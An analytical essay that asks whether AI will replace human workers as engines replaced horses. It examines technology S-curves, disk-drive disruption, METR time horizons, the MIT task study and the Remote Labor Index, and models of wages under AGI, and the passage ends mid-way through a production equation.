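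Even a replacement that took decades could be too fast for workers to adjust painlessly. The number of American farm horses and mules fell by an average of only about 5% a year after 1918. If people work for about forty years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. Retirement could therefore absorb only about half of a decline that fast, even if employers hired no young people.

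## Do new technologies reliably start worse and then overtake?

The speed of replacement matters only if AI becomes able to do people's jobs. Many who expect this rely on a general rule that new technologies start out worse than old ones and then overtake them. By this rule, AI's current mistakes hardly count against it, because the first cars were unreliable too. The rule gets much of its credibility from Richard Foster and the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen, though their versions differ.

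### Foster's curve and Christensen's disk drives

Foster offered the performance S-curve as a forecasting tool in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. A firm that compares its results with the effort it puts in can see when its technology has little room left to improve. In the rest of his theory, as the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis summarise it in *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), technologies follow one another along successive S-curves, and leading firms fail when they don't switch to the newer technology that is passing theirs.

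In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) studied the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. The drives' parts behaved much as Foster would have predicted. With the original type of recording head and disk, engineers raised storage density from 1 megabit per square inch in 1976 to 20 in 1989, and then progress began to level off. Newer types of heads and disks took over, and established firms led every change.

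Those firms failed when smaller drives arrived. Around 1980, mainframe makers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes, as the standard 14-inch drives did. New firms began selling 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. These held too little for mainframes, so the new firms sold them to minicomputer makers, who cared more about physical size. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40% a year, while the capacity a typical mainframe needed grew by only 15%. By the mid-1980s the small drives held enough for the cheaper mainframes, and every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry.

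In this version, the challenger only has to become good enough for the incumbent's customers, not overtake the incumbent. The capacity of 14-inch drives was growing by 22% a year. At those rates, a 40-megabyte drive takes about ten years to meet a need that starts at 300 megabytes, but about fifteen to catch a rival drive that starts at the same capacity. Similarly, an AI system could take over a job before it matched the best workers, if the employer didn't need work of that quality.

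Christensen thought the pattern was very regular. He wrote that new entrants had led the industry in every disruptive change, his term for changes like the small drives. He predicted that firms with such technologies "will always improve their products' performance" and eventually take over the older markets.

### What happened to 36 technologies

Sood and Tellis tested these ideas by measuring performance year by year. Their first study, from 2005, covered 14 technologies in four markets. Performance mostly went through long periods of no improvement, each followed by a sharp jump, rather than following an S-curve. The performance lines of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed, contrary to the usual picture in which the newcomer's line crosses the old technology's once.

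Their second study, published in 2011, covers 36 technologies in seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording, painkillers and data transfer. They count something as a separate technology only if it works on a different scientific principle, so a tungsten filament counts as an improvement to the incandescent lamp, while the LED counts as a new technology. They use one main measure of performance in each market, such as light per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers, and score a technology each year by its best product.

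They included every such technology that firms had sold in those markets, whether or not it succeeded. For each one, they recorded whether it was worse or better than the best existing technology when it first went on sale, whether it later took the lead on performance, and whether a firm selling it went on to pass the market leader.

Their percentages imply that 17 of the 36 technologies started out worse and 19 started out better, so starting worse is common but isn't the rule. Of the 17 that started worse, six (about one in three) later overtook the incumbent on performance, and in five cases a firm selling the new technology displaced the market leader.

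That success rate is probably too low. The 17 include the incandescent lamp of 1879, which had no earlier rival in the sample to overtake. If the first technology in every market was among the 17, leaving them out would raise the rate to six in ten. The lighting data also stop in 2000, so LEDs count as a failure. They went on sale in 1971, performing far worse than other lamps, and had overtaken none of them by 2000, but they have since become the standard household lamp. Sood and Tellis checked for this problem by comparing technologies from before and after 1960, and found that the later ones had overtaken more often, though still far less often than the theory implies.

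Allowing for all this, new technologies that start out worse seem to overtake the old ones somewhere between a third and two thirds of the time, so the pattern is common but not reliable.

Overtaking was not always permanent either. Gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through low-pressure gas, lost the lead to arc lamps after years without progress. Almost twenty years later a large improvement put them ahead again. The sample contains four such reversals, two in lighting and two in computer memory.

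Fast improvement and a lower price at launch did raise a newcomer's chances. The price finding rests on very few cases, because only about four of the 36 technologies were cheaper than the incumbent at launch. AI is unusual in having this advantage, since in tasks like translation it costs almost nothing next to a person's wage. If the price finding holds, AI has better odds than a typical newcomer.

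### The winners people remember

Famous examples suffer from selection bias because people are more likely to remember technologies that won. Cars won, so people know that early cars were worse than horses. Steam ploughing engines also competed with farm horses, but they are mostly forgotten because the number of farm horses kept rising until gasoline tractors arrived. Famous examples can show how many winners started out worse, but a forecaster needs to know how many technologies that start out worse go on to win.

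Even the famous examples often don't fit the pattern neatly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports interviews with experts on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used to illustrate the theory. The experts thought that only seven cases had all four of its main elements. That count makes the theory look worse than it is, because most cases failed on the same element, the claim that incumbents had been giving customers more than they needed. The element that matters most for the horse analogy is whether the incumbents ended up in trouble, and there the experts agreed with Christensen in 48 cases, or 62%. But he and Raynor had picked all 77 as examples, so the rate among challengers in general is probably lower.

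The 1.8-inch disk drive held less than the standard 2.5-inch drive and never overtook it. In his 1997 book, Christensen treated it as the next small drive to overtake larger ones. Its first large market was portable heart monitors, which the big drive makers did not serve, and by 1995 newcomers had 98% of its sales. Christensen and a colleague, Joseph Bower, had already warned that makers of larger drives were ignoring it just as their predecessors had ignored earlier small drives. When Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks turned out to be right, as the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives went on to dominate the industry and companies stopped making the 1.8-inch one.

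Christensen knew the disk drive industry better than almost any other scholar, and he thought the early years of the 1.8-inch drive looked just like those of earlier drives that had succeeded. He and Raynor made a similar mistake in 2003, when they predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging in medicine. X-ray methods kept improving and magnetic resonance imaging spread, which left ultrasound with specialised uses such as prenatal care.

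### Why the early years do not show the ceiling

A simple calculation shows why early data are such a poor guide. Take two technologies whose performance starts at 1 and grows along a logistic curve, the standard equation for an S-shape:

y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−0.5t))

Here y is performance after t years and K is the ceiling, which is 100 for one technology and 1,000 for the other. The 0.5 is the initial growth rate, which works out at about 65% a year.

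| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 |
| 14 | 92 | 523 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 957 |

After four years the two differ by about 6%, which is less than the error in many performance measurements, but after fourteen years one is nearly six times as good as the other.

The ceiling has almost no effect on growth until the technology gets near it. The growth rate is 0.5 × (1 − y/K), where y/K is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. In year four, that fraction is 0.07 for the lower ceiling and 0.007 for the higher one, so the growth rates are 0.465 and 0.496. With perfect data and a known starting rate, a forecaster could tell the two rates apart.

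Forecasting is harder in practice because forecasters also have to estimate the starting rate from the same data. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the true starting rate is 0.5, but a forecaster assumes a ceiling of 1,000 and a starting rate of 0.486. The forecaster's curve matches the true one in year four and is within about 1% of it in year two. By year fourteen it predicts 474, while the real figure is 92.

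Adoption curves are easier to project than performance curves because a technology's share of a market can't exceed 100%, and the Fisher–Pry equation has that ceiling built in. The share may still level off below 100%, as it did for coal and oil in energy markets. A performance curve has no built-in ceiling. If Sood and Tellis are right that progress usually comes in steps, performance usually doesn't follow a smooth curve either, so a plateau may be a lasting limit or a pause before the next improvement.

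### Is AI progress levelling off?

AI's mistakes are weak evidence about whether it will replace people, because technologies that succeeded and technologies that failed often looked alike at this stage. For the same reason, the fact that cars also started out worse than horses is a poor argument that AI will overtake human workers.

AI's rapid improvement is better evidence, but many charts of it are hard to use because their scales have a maximum. Test scores can't go above 100%, so they flatten as models approach a perfect mark, even if AI is still improving. Much of the debate has therefore centred on a chart from METR, the testing organisation whose data Infante used to date the change in knowledge work. It gives each model a "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-4, which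 OpenAI released in 2023, the time horizon was four minutes. Time horizons have no maximum, so a levelling-off would be easier to see.

The exponential rise in METR's chart continues through its last model, Claude Mythos, from May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an October reanalysis of METR's data, reproduces that rise but questions how well time horizons measure AI's abilities. The horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, and they are all software tasks, so the rise is little direct evidence about AI's ability to do nursing or plumbing.

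*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the trend in time horizons to the end of 2030, using only the ten models on the chart with "gpt" in their names and leaving out the other 22. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon. Because such a line has no ceiling, the projection would show continued growth even if a plateau were a year away.

The best statistical case for a plateau is in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). The paper splits AI's ability into two S-curves, one for the base model, which developers train on huge amounts of text, and one for reasoning, which newer models gain from extra training in working through a problem before answering. In this analysis, the base-model curve passed its midpoint just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The paper projects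 that the reasoning curve will pass its midpoint soon and that AI's abilities will then level off. An S-shaped version of this statistical model fits METR's data much better than an exponential version.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The two-part model also fits better than METR's own exponential line, but it has more adjustable numbers, which usually improves a fit, and the paper states that the comparison isn't rigorous. If the reasoning curve hasn't reached its midpoint, the data so far would look nearly the same with a low ceiling as with a high one. METR's later data show no slowdown, but they extend only three months past the forecast.

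An S-curve fitted to base models alone in late 2024 would have forecast a plateau, and would have been wrong because reasoning training was just beginning to add to AI's abilities. The February forecast could be wrong for the same reason, since it assumes that no third source of improvement will appear. A similar assumption would have failed for disk drives. Each type of recording head levelled off, but the industry kept moving to new ones, and the data stored per square inch of disk grew about 22,000-fold between 1967 and 1995.

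Assuming that another method will always arrive in time would be just as unsafe. For gas-discharge lamps, the next one took almost twenty years to arrive. A forecast of AI's ceiling has to be based on what drives AI's improvement, mainly computing power, data and algorithms.

The cost of computing power is the clearest reason to expect a slowdown at some point. If spending on it started at 1% of the world's output and doubled every year, it would exceed the whole of that output within seven years. Spending can't keep growing that fast, though better chips would let computing power keep rising for a while after spending levelled off. We can't tell from this arithmetic how capable AI will be by then. Progress could slow sooner if investors lost patience and stopped funding it.

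Data is a less certain limit than it used to seem. A method that learned only from human-written text would eventually run short of it, but a model can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. This works less well where nobody can check the result quickly, as in teaching, where it may take years to find out whether a lesson helped the pupil. Limited data is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a plateau in some kinds of work than in others.

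Algorithms are the hardest to forecast, because a chart of past progress can't show methods that nobody has invented yet. Reasoning training is a recent example. If AI speeds up research on its own methods, such improvements could come faster, which is probably the best argument for continued growth. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who think replacement will take decades, expect AI to keep improving indefinitely.

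Over the next year or two, growth looks much more likely to continue than to plateau, since the trend has held and nobody has identified a limit that is about to slow it. Over ten or twenty years, the chart is little help, and the limits on computing power matter more.

A plateau in AI would protect only the jobs that need more than AI could do at that point. In the two-ceilings example, if a job needs performance of 50, the technology with the lower ceiling gets there in about nine years and the other in about eight, so the ceiling hardly matters to the worker. If the job needs 300, the technology with the lower ceiling never gets there, and the other takes about twelve years.

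## Does AI overtake workers suddenly or gradually?

In "Horses", Andy Jones argues that workers whose jobs AI will eventually be able to do will get very little warning, because a machine can improve steadily for decades and still match its rivals suddenly. His main examples are chess and the horse, and both can be checked with simple arithmetic.

### A steady climb and a quick crossing

Chess is the cleaner case. Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 90% means odds of nine to one, so the stronger player needs a lead of

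400 × log₁₀(9) ≈ 382 points

A chess program has to gain about 763 Elo points to go from scoring 10% against a grandmaster, when it is 382 points behind, to scoring 90%, when it is 382 points ahead. At Jones's 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years.

| Program's rating minus grandmaster's | Program's expected score | Years from drawing level |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 16 before |
| −382 | 10% | 7.6 before |
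| −200 | 24% | 4 before |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +200 | 76% | 4 after |
| +382 | 90% | 7.6 after |
| +800 | 99% | 16 after |

At that pace, the ten years Jones gives for the crossing are only enough to go from 20% to 80%. Completing the crossing in that time would take about 76 points a year, so one of his figures must be rough.

His broader point still holds. A program gains 2,000 points over forty years, and less than 40% of that gain falls in the range where the result is in much doubt.

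But steady progress also makes it easy to predict when a program will draw level. For years, its results alone would have made it look hopeless. But anyone who tracked ratings could have worked out that a program 800 points behind and gaining 50 a year was 16 years from drawing level. So the surprise in Jones's story depends on people watching the wrong number, or on nobody having the right one.

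Chess also differs from most work in that the loser gets nothing for playing nearly as well as the winner. An employer can usually use slightly worse work and pay less for it. The chess mechanism applies most directly where a buyer picks one supplier for the whole task based on quality.

### When the horses went

Jones says that 90% of American horses vanished between 1930 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the pulling power of farm animals fell by 53% in those years, with a drop of about two thirds in the Midwest but only 11% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. The share of American farms with a horse or a mule fell from 80% in 1930 to 54% in 1950.

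The decline had also begun earlier, after 1918 for all farm horses and mules and after 1923 for those of working age. A fall of nearly 90% took about forty years, twice as long as Jones says. His description is much better suited to towns, where most horses disappeared between 1910 and 1925.

Jones's rate for engines, about 20% a decade for two centuries, holds up better. DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* puts the thermal efficiency of steam engines, the share of a fuel's energy that they turn into work, at 0.5% around 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% by 1900. That is a fortyfold gain in 150 years, or about 28% a decade. Jones's rate gives a 38-fold gain in 200 years, so he has the size of the improvement about right. But efficiency grew less steadily than he suggests, by about 38% a decade from 1800 to 1850 and 15% a decade from 1850 to 1900.

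The bigger problem is that what happened to horses depended on which jobs each new machine could do, not on efficiency. Farm horses did more kinds of jobs than town horses. There was no single scale, like a chess rating, on which engines caught up with horses.

### How long a task AI can finish

Jones's chess pattern requires a scale that rises steadily, and METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to build one for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest takes eight hours and involves speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

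Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average also did most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded. Twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times, and a computer scored the results. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(p/(1−p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

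Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The constant β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon h doubled about every 207 days, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks. The same curve gives success rates of 90% on tasks of about nine minutes and 10% on tasks of about 26 hours.

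This makes it possible to calculate how quickly AI overtakes workers on a task of fixed length. For AI's success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon has to grow about 160-fold, or a little over seven doublings. At one doubling every 207 days, that takes about four years. A similar calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives 14 months for the step from 50% to 80%.

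The pace has since increased. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, AI would take only about two and a half years to go from failing at nearly all day-long tasks to finishing nearly all of them, and a software engineer could stay in one job for that long.

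METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The longest tasks are the least certain, because as of January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

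*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* warns that a chart of time horizons can make a small improvement look like a leap. In METR's data, tasks that take people anywhere from two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore rise from four minutes to fifteen while its chance of success on any given task barely changes.

The same reanalysis found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and had the odds of success implied by the model's horizon. So a model with a one-hour horizon, which succeeds at one-hour tasks 50% of the time on average, usually succeeds every time at some of them and fails every time at others. A rise in that average therefore reflects many separate switches from failing to succeeding at individual tasks.

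### What experienced workers would accept

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested a much wider range of work than METR. They call METR's pattern a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly becomes able to do tasks of one length after another. They contrast it with a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually at short and long tasks alike.

The study began with the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 tasks that make up American occupations, and used GPT-4 to select those where AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic scenarios of about 150 words for each selected task. Each scenario went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which could answer in up to 700 words.

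People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The July 2026 version has 60,845 evaluations covering 6,648 tasks.

Workers accepted 60% of the answers without changes. They rated 50% as at least as good as an average worker's and 27% as better. Scores were only slightly lower on longer tasks. When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to METR's data. The table starts both curves from a 60% success rate.

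| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times shorter | 72% | 93% |
| 10 times shorter | 66% | 82% |
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times longer | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times longer | 47% | 15% |

The result held up as the sample grew. In the first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.31 using 17,205 evaluations.

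The models still improved quickly. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. The length of task they could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's rate.

Because AI's success rate hardly depends on task length, raising it by a few percentage points lets AI complete tasks many times longer at the same level of reliability. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. Their figures imply that the logarithm of the odds of success rises by about 0.36 a year. This rate corresponds to α in the Fisher–Pry equation, so we can directly compare how long each crossing takes.

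| Crossing | α per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs against a grandmaster | 0.29 | 15 |
| Text-based work tasks, MIT study | 0.36 | 12 |
| Software tasks of a fixed length, METR, 2019–2025 pace | 1.05 | 4 |
| The same, with a doubling every four months | 1.8 | 2.5 |

By the MIT figures, AI overtakes people about as fast as the chess programs did, or as fast as cars overtook horses on American roads. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will succeed at most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because they doubt that spending on computing power can keep growing as it has.

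### Why the two results differ

Mertens and colleagues test several explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always get right, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changes METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long the tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mixing strong and weak models doesn't explain the flatness either, because the curves for single models are mostly flat too.

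They think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks tend to have one right answer, while office work often has many acceptable ones.

Differences between occupations can't fully explain this, though. In computing and mathematical jobs, the field closest to METR's, the slope in the MIT study was −0.29, close to the average. The format of the test probably matters more. One of the study's week-long tasks is to design a nine-month programme to train future supervisors at a factory with 1,200 employees. A person might spend a week on that, interviewing managers and checking the budget, but the model gets all the facts in a paragraph and writes about a page.

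Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. In such work, an early mistake can ruin everything after it, which is why success on METR's long tasks drops so steeply. A worker reading a fluent plan may also miss errors that a computer check would catch. The rising-tide result is therefore good evidence about how AI does on short pieces of writing, but much weaker evidence about whole assignments. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025.

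### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whole assignments. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

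MIT FutureTech's April announcement of the MIT study, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), contrasted forecasts of rapid progress with the finding that AI was "still failing at 95%+ of remote freelance projects". Seven months later the failure rate was under 59%. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which gives an α of around 3, faster than any other crossing in the table above.

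Two scores are too few to establish the shape of a curve. The same Anthropic comparison gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so about half of the gain is the gap between one new model and its nearest rivals. Still, this short record looks far more like METR's sudden wave than a gradual tide. AI seems to go from useless to competitive fastest on projects that need many connected steps.

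### Sudden for a task, a job or an economy

AI can take over a single task abruptly even when its average success rate across tasks rises gradually. It tends to pass or fail a given task consistently, so the person who does that task may see it suddenly go from failing to succeeding. Employers also set their own thresholds. In Infante's example, a translation firm stops needing its translator once AI's accuracy rises from 97% to 98%. At the MIT study's pace, a success rate would take about seven years to climb from 70% to 97%, but only about one more year to reach 98%, when the translator would lose the work.

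A job contains many tasks, and AI may overtake workers at each one at a different time. The further apart those times are, the more gradually the job is lost. If AI overtakes workers at a job's twenty tasks one by one, evenly spread over twenty years, the job loses 5% of its tasks a year, however sudden each loss is. Farm horses lost their work in roughly this way.

AI's weaknesses suggest that it will overtake workers at different times on different tasks within a job. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. AI could take over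 an engineer's coding within three years, while the engineer continues to decide what to build for much longer.

The MIT data suggest the opposite for jobs made up mostly of writing. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written side of installation and repair. At an α of 0.36, legal work trails repair by only a little over two years. Newer models also improved by similar amounts across most kinds of job. On these figures, AI overtakes workers slowly in each kind of job, but in nearly all of them at about the same time, so a worker who moves to a different text-based task gains little time. Mertens and colleagues likewise warn that a rising tide leaves fewer kinds of work out of AI's reach.

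The effect on the whole economy depends on when AI overtakes workers at each task and how quickly firms respond. Mertens and colleagues measured what AI can do when it has all the information it needs, which many firms would find costly to supply, and their sample included little physical work. Employment across the economy would collapse within two or three years only if AI overtook workers in most occupations at once and employers responded immediately, and neither METR's results nor the MIT study shows that.

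If AI took over text-based work at the MIT study's pace and employers adopted it just as fast, AI's share of that work would rise from 10% to 90% in about twelve years, or nearly seven percentage points a year. That is more than twice as fast as workers retire.

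## Can machines push pay below the cost of living?

Losing tasks faster than people retire would matter much less if displaced workers could find other work that paid enough to live on. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) argue from comparative advantage that most people will still have useful tasks even after robots become far more capable. They call it "nonsensical" to predict that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything.

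By definition, a machine can't be relatively better at everything, so people will have a comparative advantage in something. But comparative advantage determines only who should do which task, not what the task pays. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the example of Africa, where about 78% of people cannot afford a healthy diet, although all of them must have a comparative advantage in something.

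### A horse, a tractor and two prices

In the earlier example of a farm with one horse and one tractor, the horse could plough one acre or haul five ton-miles in a day, while the tractor could plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. Each acre the horse ploughed saved the tractor a fifth of a day, enough time to haul ten more ton-miles.

If haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, a tractor earns $5 for a day's hauling. Its owner won't plough for less than $5 a day, so ploughing costs $1 an acre. The horse can earn $1 a day by ploughing or 50 cents by hauling, and in this example its feed and care cost 80 cents a day.

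| Haulage, per ton-mile | Ploughing, per acre | Tractor's earnings per day | Horse's best earnings per day | Left after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | 20 cents |
| 8 cents | 80 cents | $4.00 | 80 cents | 0 |
| 5 cents | 50 cents | $2.50 | 50 cents | −30 cents |

Prices in the table fall from top to bottom as farmers buy more tractors. The horse works as well as before, and ploughing is its best job in every row, but at 5 cents a ton-mile the farmer loses 30 cents a day by keeping the horse.

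The most the horse can earn is always a fifth of what the tractor earns, because the tractor is five times as good at ploughing. The same rule limits a worker's pay. Suppose an AI system costs $20 an hour to run and does four times as much work as a worker, even in the job where that worker compares best with it. Unless customers want a person, an employer has no reason to pay that worker more than $5 an hour.

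The ceiling on pay could get very low. The AI researcher Davidad, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #99* (2025), estimates that in 10 to 20 years an hour of desk work by a human-equivalent AI could cost about 8 pence for the chip and 2 pence for the solar panel, plus rent on a fifth of a square metre of desert. At that price, a person working sixty hours a week would earn about £6 a week.

### Can the number of machines keep growing?

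The horse's work has some value because the farm has only one tractor. Mowshowitz accepts that comparative advantage gives human work some positive value if the number of AIs is fixed. He objects that this number isn't fixed, because the money that pays for a person's upkeep could buy more AI instead.

On the farm, a horse that costs 80 cents a day does ploughing that frees the first tractor to haul ten ton-miles, or 8 cents per ton-mile. If a second tractor costs $2.50 a day and hauls fifty ton-miles, its haulage costs 5 cents per ton-mile. A farmer who needs more haulage should buy the second tractor, even though the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

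The economics blogger Noah Smith disagrees in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, he assumes that something, perhaps chip manufacturing, will always limit the number of AIs. Owners would then save AI for its most valuable uses and leave the rest to people, who could earn good pay because each hour they worked would free an expensive hour of AI time.

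For the next year or two, Smith's assumption looks reasonable for the best models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the research group's work, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on leading models at once. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers, or between 3% and 18% of the world's four billion workers. An agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person.

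The assumption is weaker where a cheaper model is good enough for the job. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. It also finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued, AI work that costs $100 an hour today would cost under $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. So even if chips stay scarce for years, that may not protect the pay of people whose work an older model can do.

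### Adding AI to the labour supply

Matthew Barnett sets out the best-known formal case for very low pay in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for people in every task, including physical work and any new tasks that people invent. He starts from a standard equation for a country's output, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

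Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (equipment, buildings and so on), and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. If pay equals labour's marginal product, it is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour means lower pay. Barnett treats AI as extra labour.

With the conventional values of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, pay falls by 54% if AI makes the labour supply ten times as large and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, pay returns to where it was. The danger in this version is that capital may take time to catch up with labour. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job.

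The Industrial Revolution shows that such a delay can be long. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British real wages rose less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They also report that the incomes of most home-based workers, such as handloom weavers, fell as factories took over their work. They argue that wages eventually rose because machines could replace only a limited number of human activities and raised demand for others. That explanation would not apply to AGI as Barnett defines it.

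Barnett then adds land, which is in fixed supply. Pay now falls even if capital keeps up with labour, just as pay fell before the Industrial Revolution whenever population grew faster than farming improved. When pay dropped below subsistence then, people starved, and the smaller workforce pushed pay back up. If AI can do the same work, pay can stay below subsistence and drop as far as the cost of running an AI.

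A fixed supply of land alone lowers pay slowly, though. Suppose land's exponent is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow tenfold, pay falls by 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology offsets the loss. If pay starts at twenty times subsistence and technology stays the same, labour and capital have to grow about ten-trillion-fold to bring it down to subsistence. If capital is fixed instead, with the earlier exponents, labour has to grow only 8,000-fold. A shortage of equipment is therefore the greater danger to pay over the next few decades, unless land matters far more to production than this equation implies.

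Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He bases the longer forecast on the physical limits to technology. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must stop eventually. But this is little evidence about the next hundred years, and Barnett himself thinks the limits are far away. His longer forecast depends on AI speeding up research enough to reach them within a century.

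### Tabarrok's replies

Tabarrok replies that AI is not the perfect substitute for human labour that Barnett's model assumes. He argues that when AI's lead over people differs by task, adding more AI raises how much a person can produce, because people can move to the tasks where AI's lead is smallest. He concedes that this doesn't guarantee higher pay, because if AI makes the things people produce abundant, their prices may fall by more than people's output rises.

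This concession matters more than whether AI is a perfect substitute. In the farm example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, so it isn't a perfect substitute, but it still displaces the horse. Real engines also had uneven advantages. The Fordson was far more useful on wheat farms than on corn farms, so Tabarrok's suggestion that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything isn't quite true.

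His better argument is that technology and capital make workers more productive. Food prices have plummeted, but farmers still make a living because each now produces so much more. Horses could not gain in this way because they can't operate tractors. He adds that wages have risen for two centuries even though population growth kept adding workers who were close to perfect substitutes for the existing ones.

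That record is encouraging, but it comes from a time when the labour supply grew slowly. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI in minutes. Technology and capital have outpaced population growth of a percent or two a year, but that is weak evidence that they would outpace a labour supply that doubled every year.

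In Tabarrok's worst case, which he thinks is unlikely, robots improve a great deal but AI's intelligence stalls. Fairly expensive robots of roughly human ability would then replace many workers while adding little to research or incomes.

Barnett agrees that technology could raise wages for many years after AGI arrives. The two disagree mainly about how fast technology that helps people will improve compared with technology that works without them.

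### Equipping people or replacing them

A toy model from an online discussion of the horse analogy turns this into a race between two growth rates. A country can use its capital in two ways. It can equip people, or it can run machines that need no people at all:

Y = A_h × K_h^(1−a) × L^a + A_r × K_r

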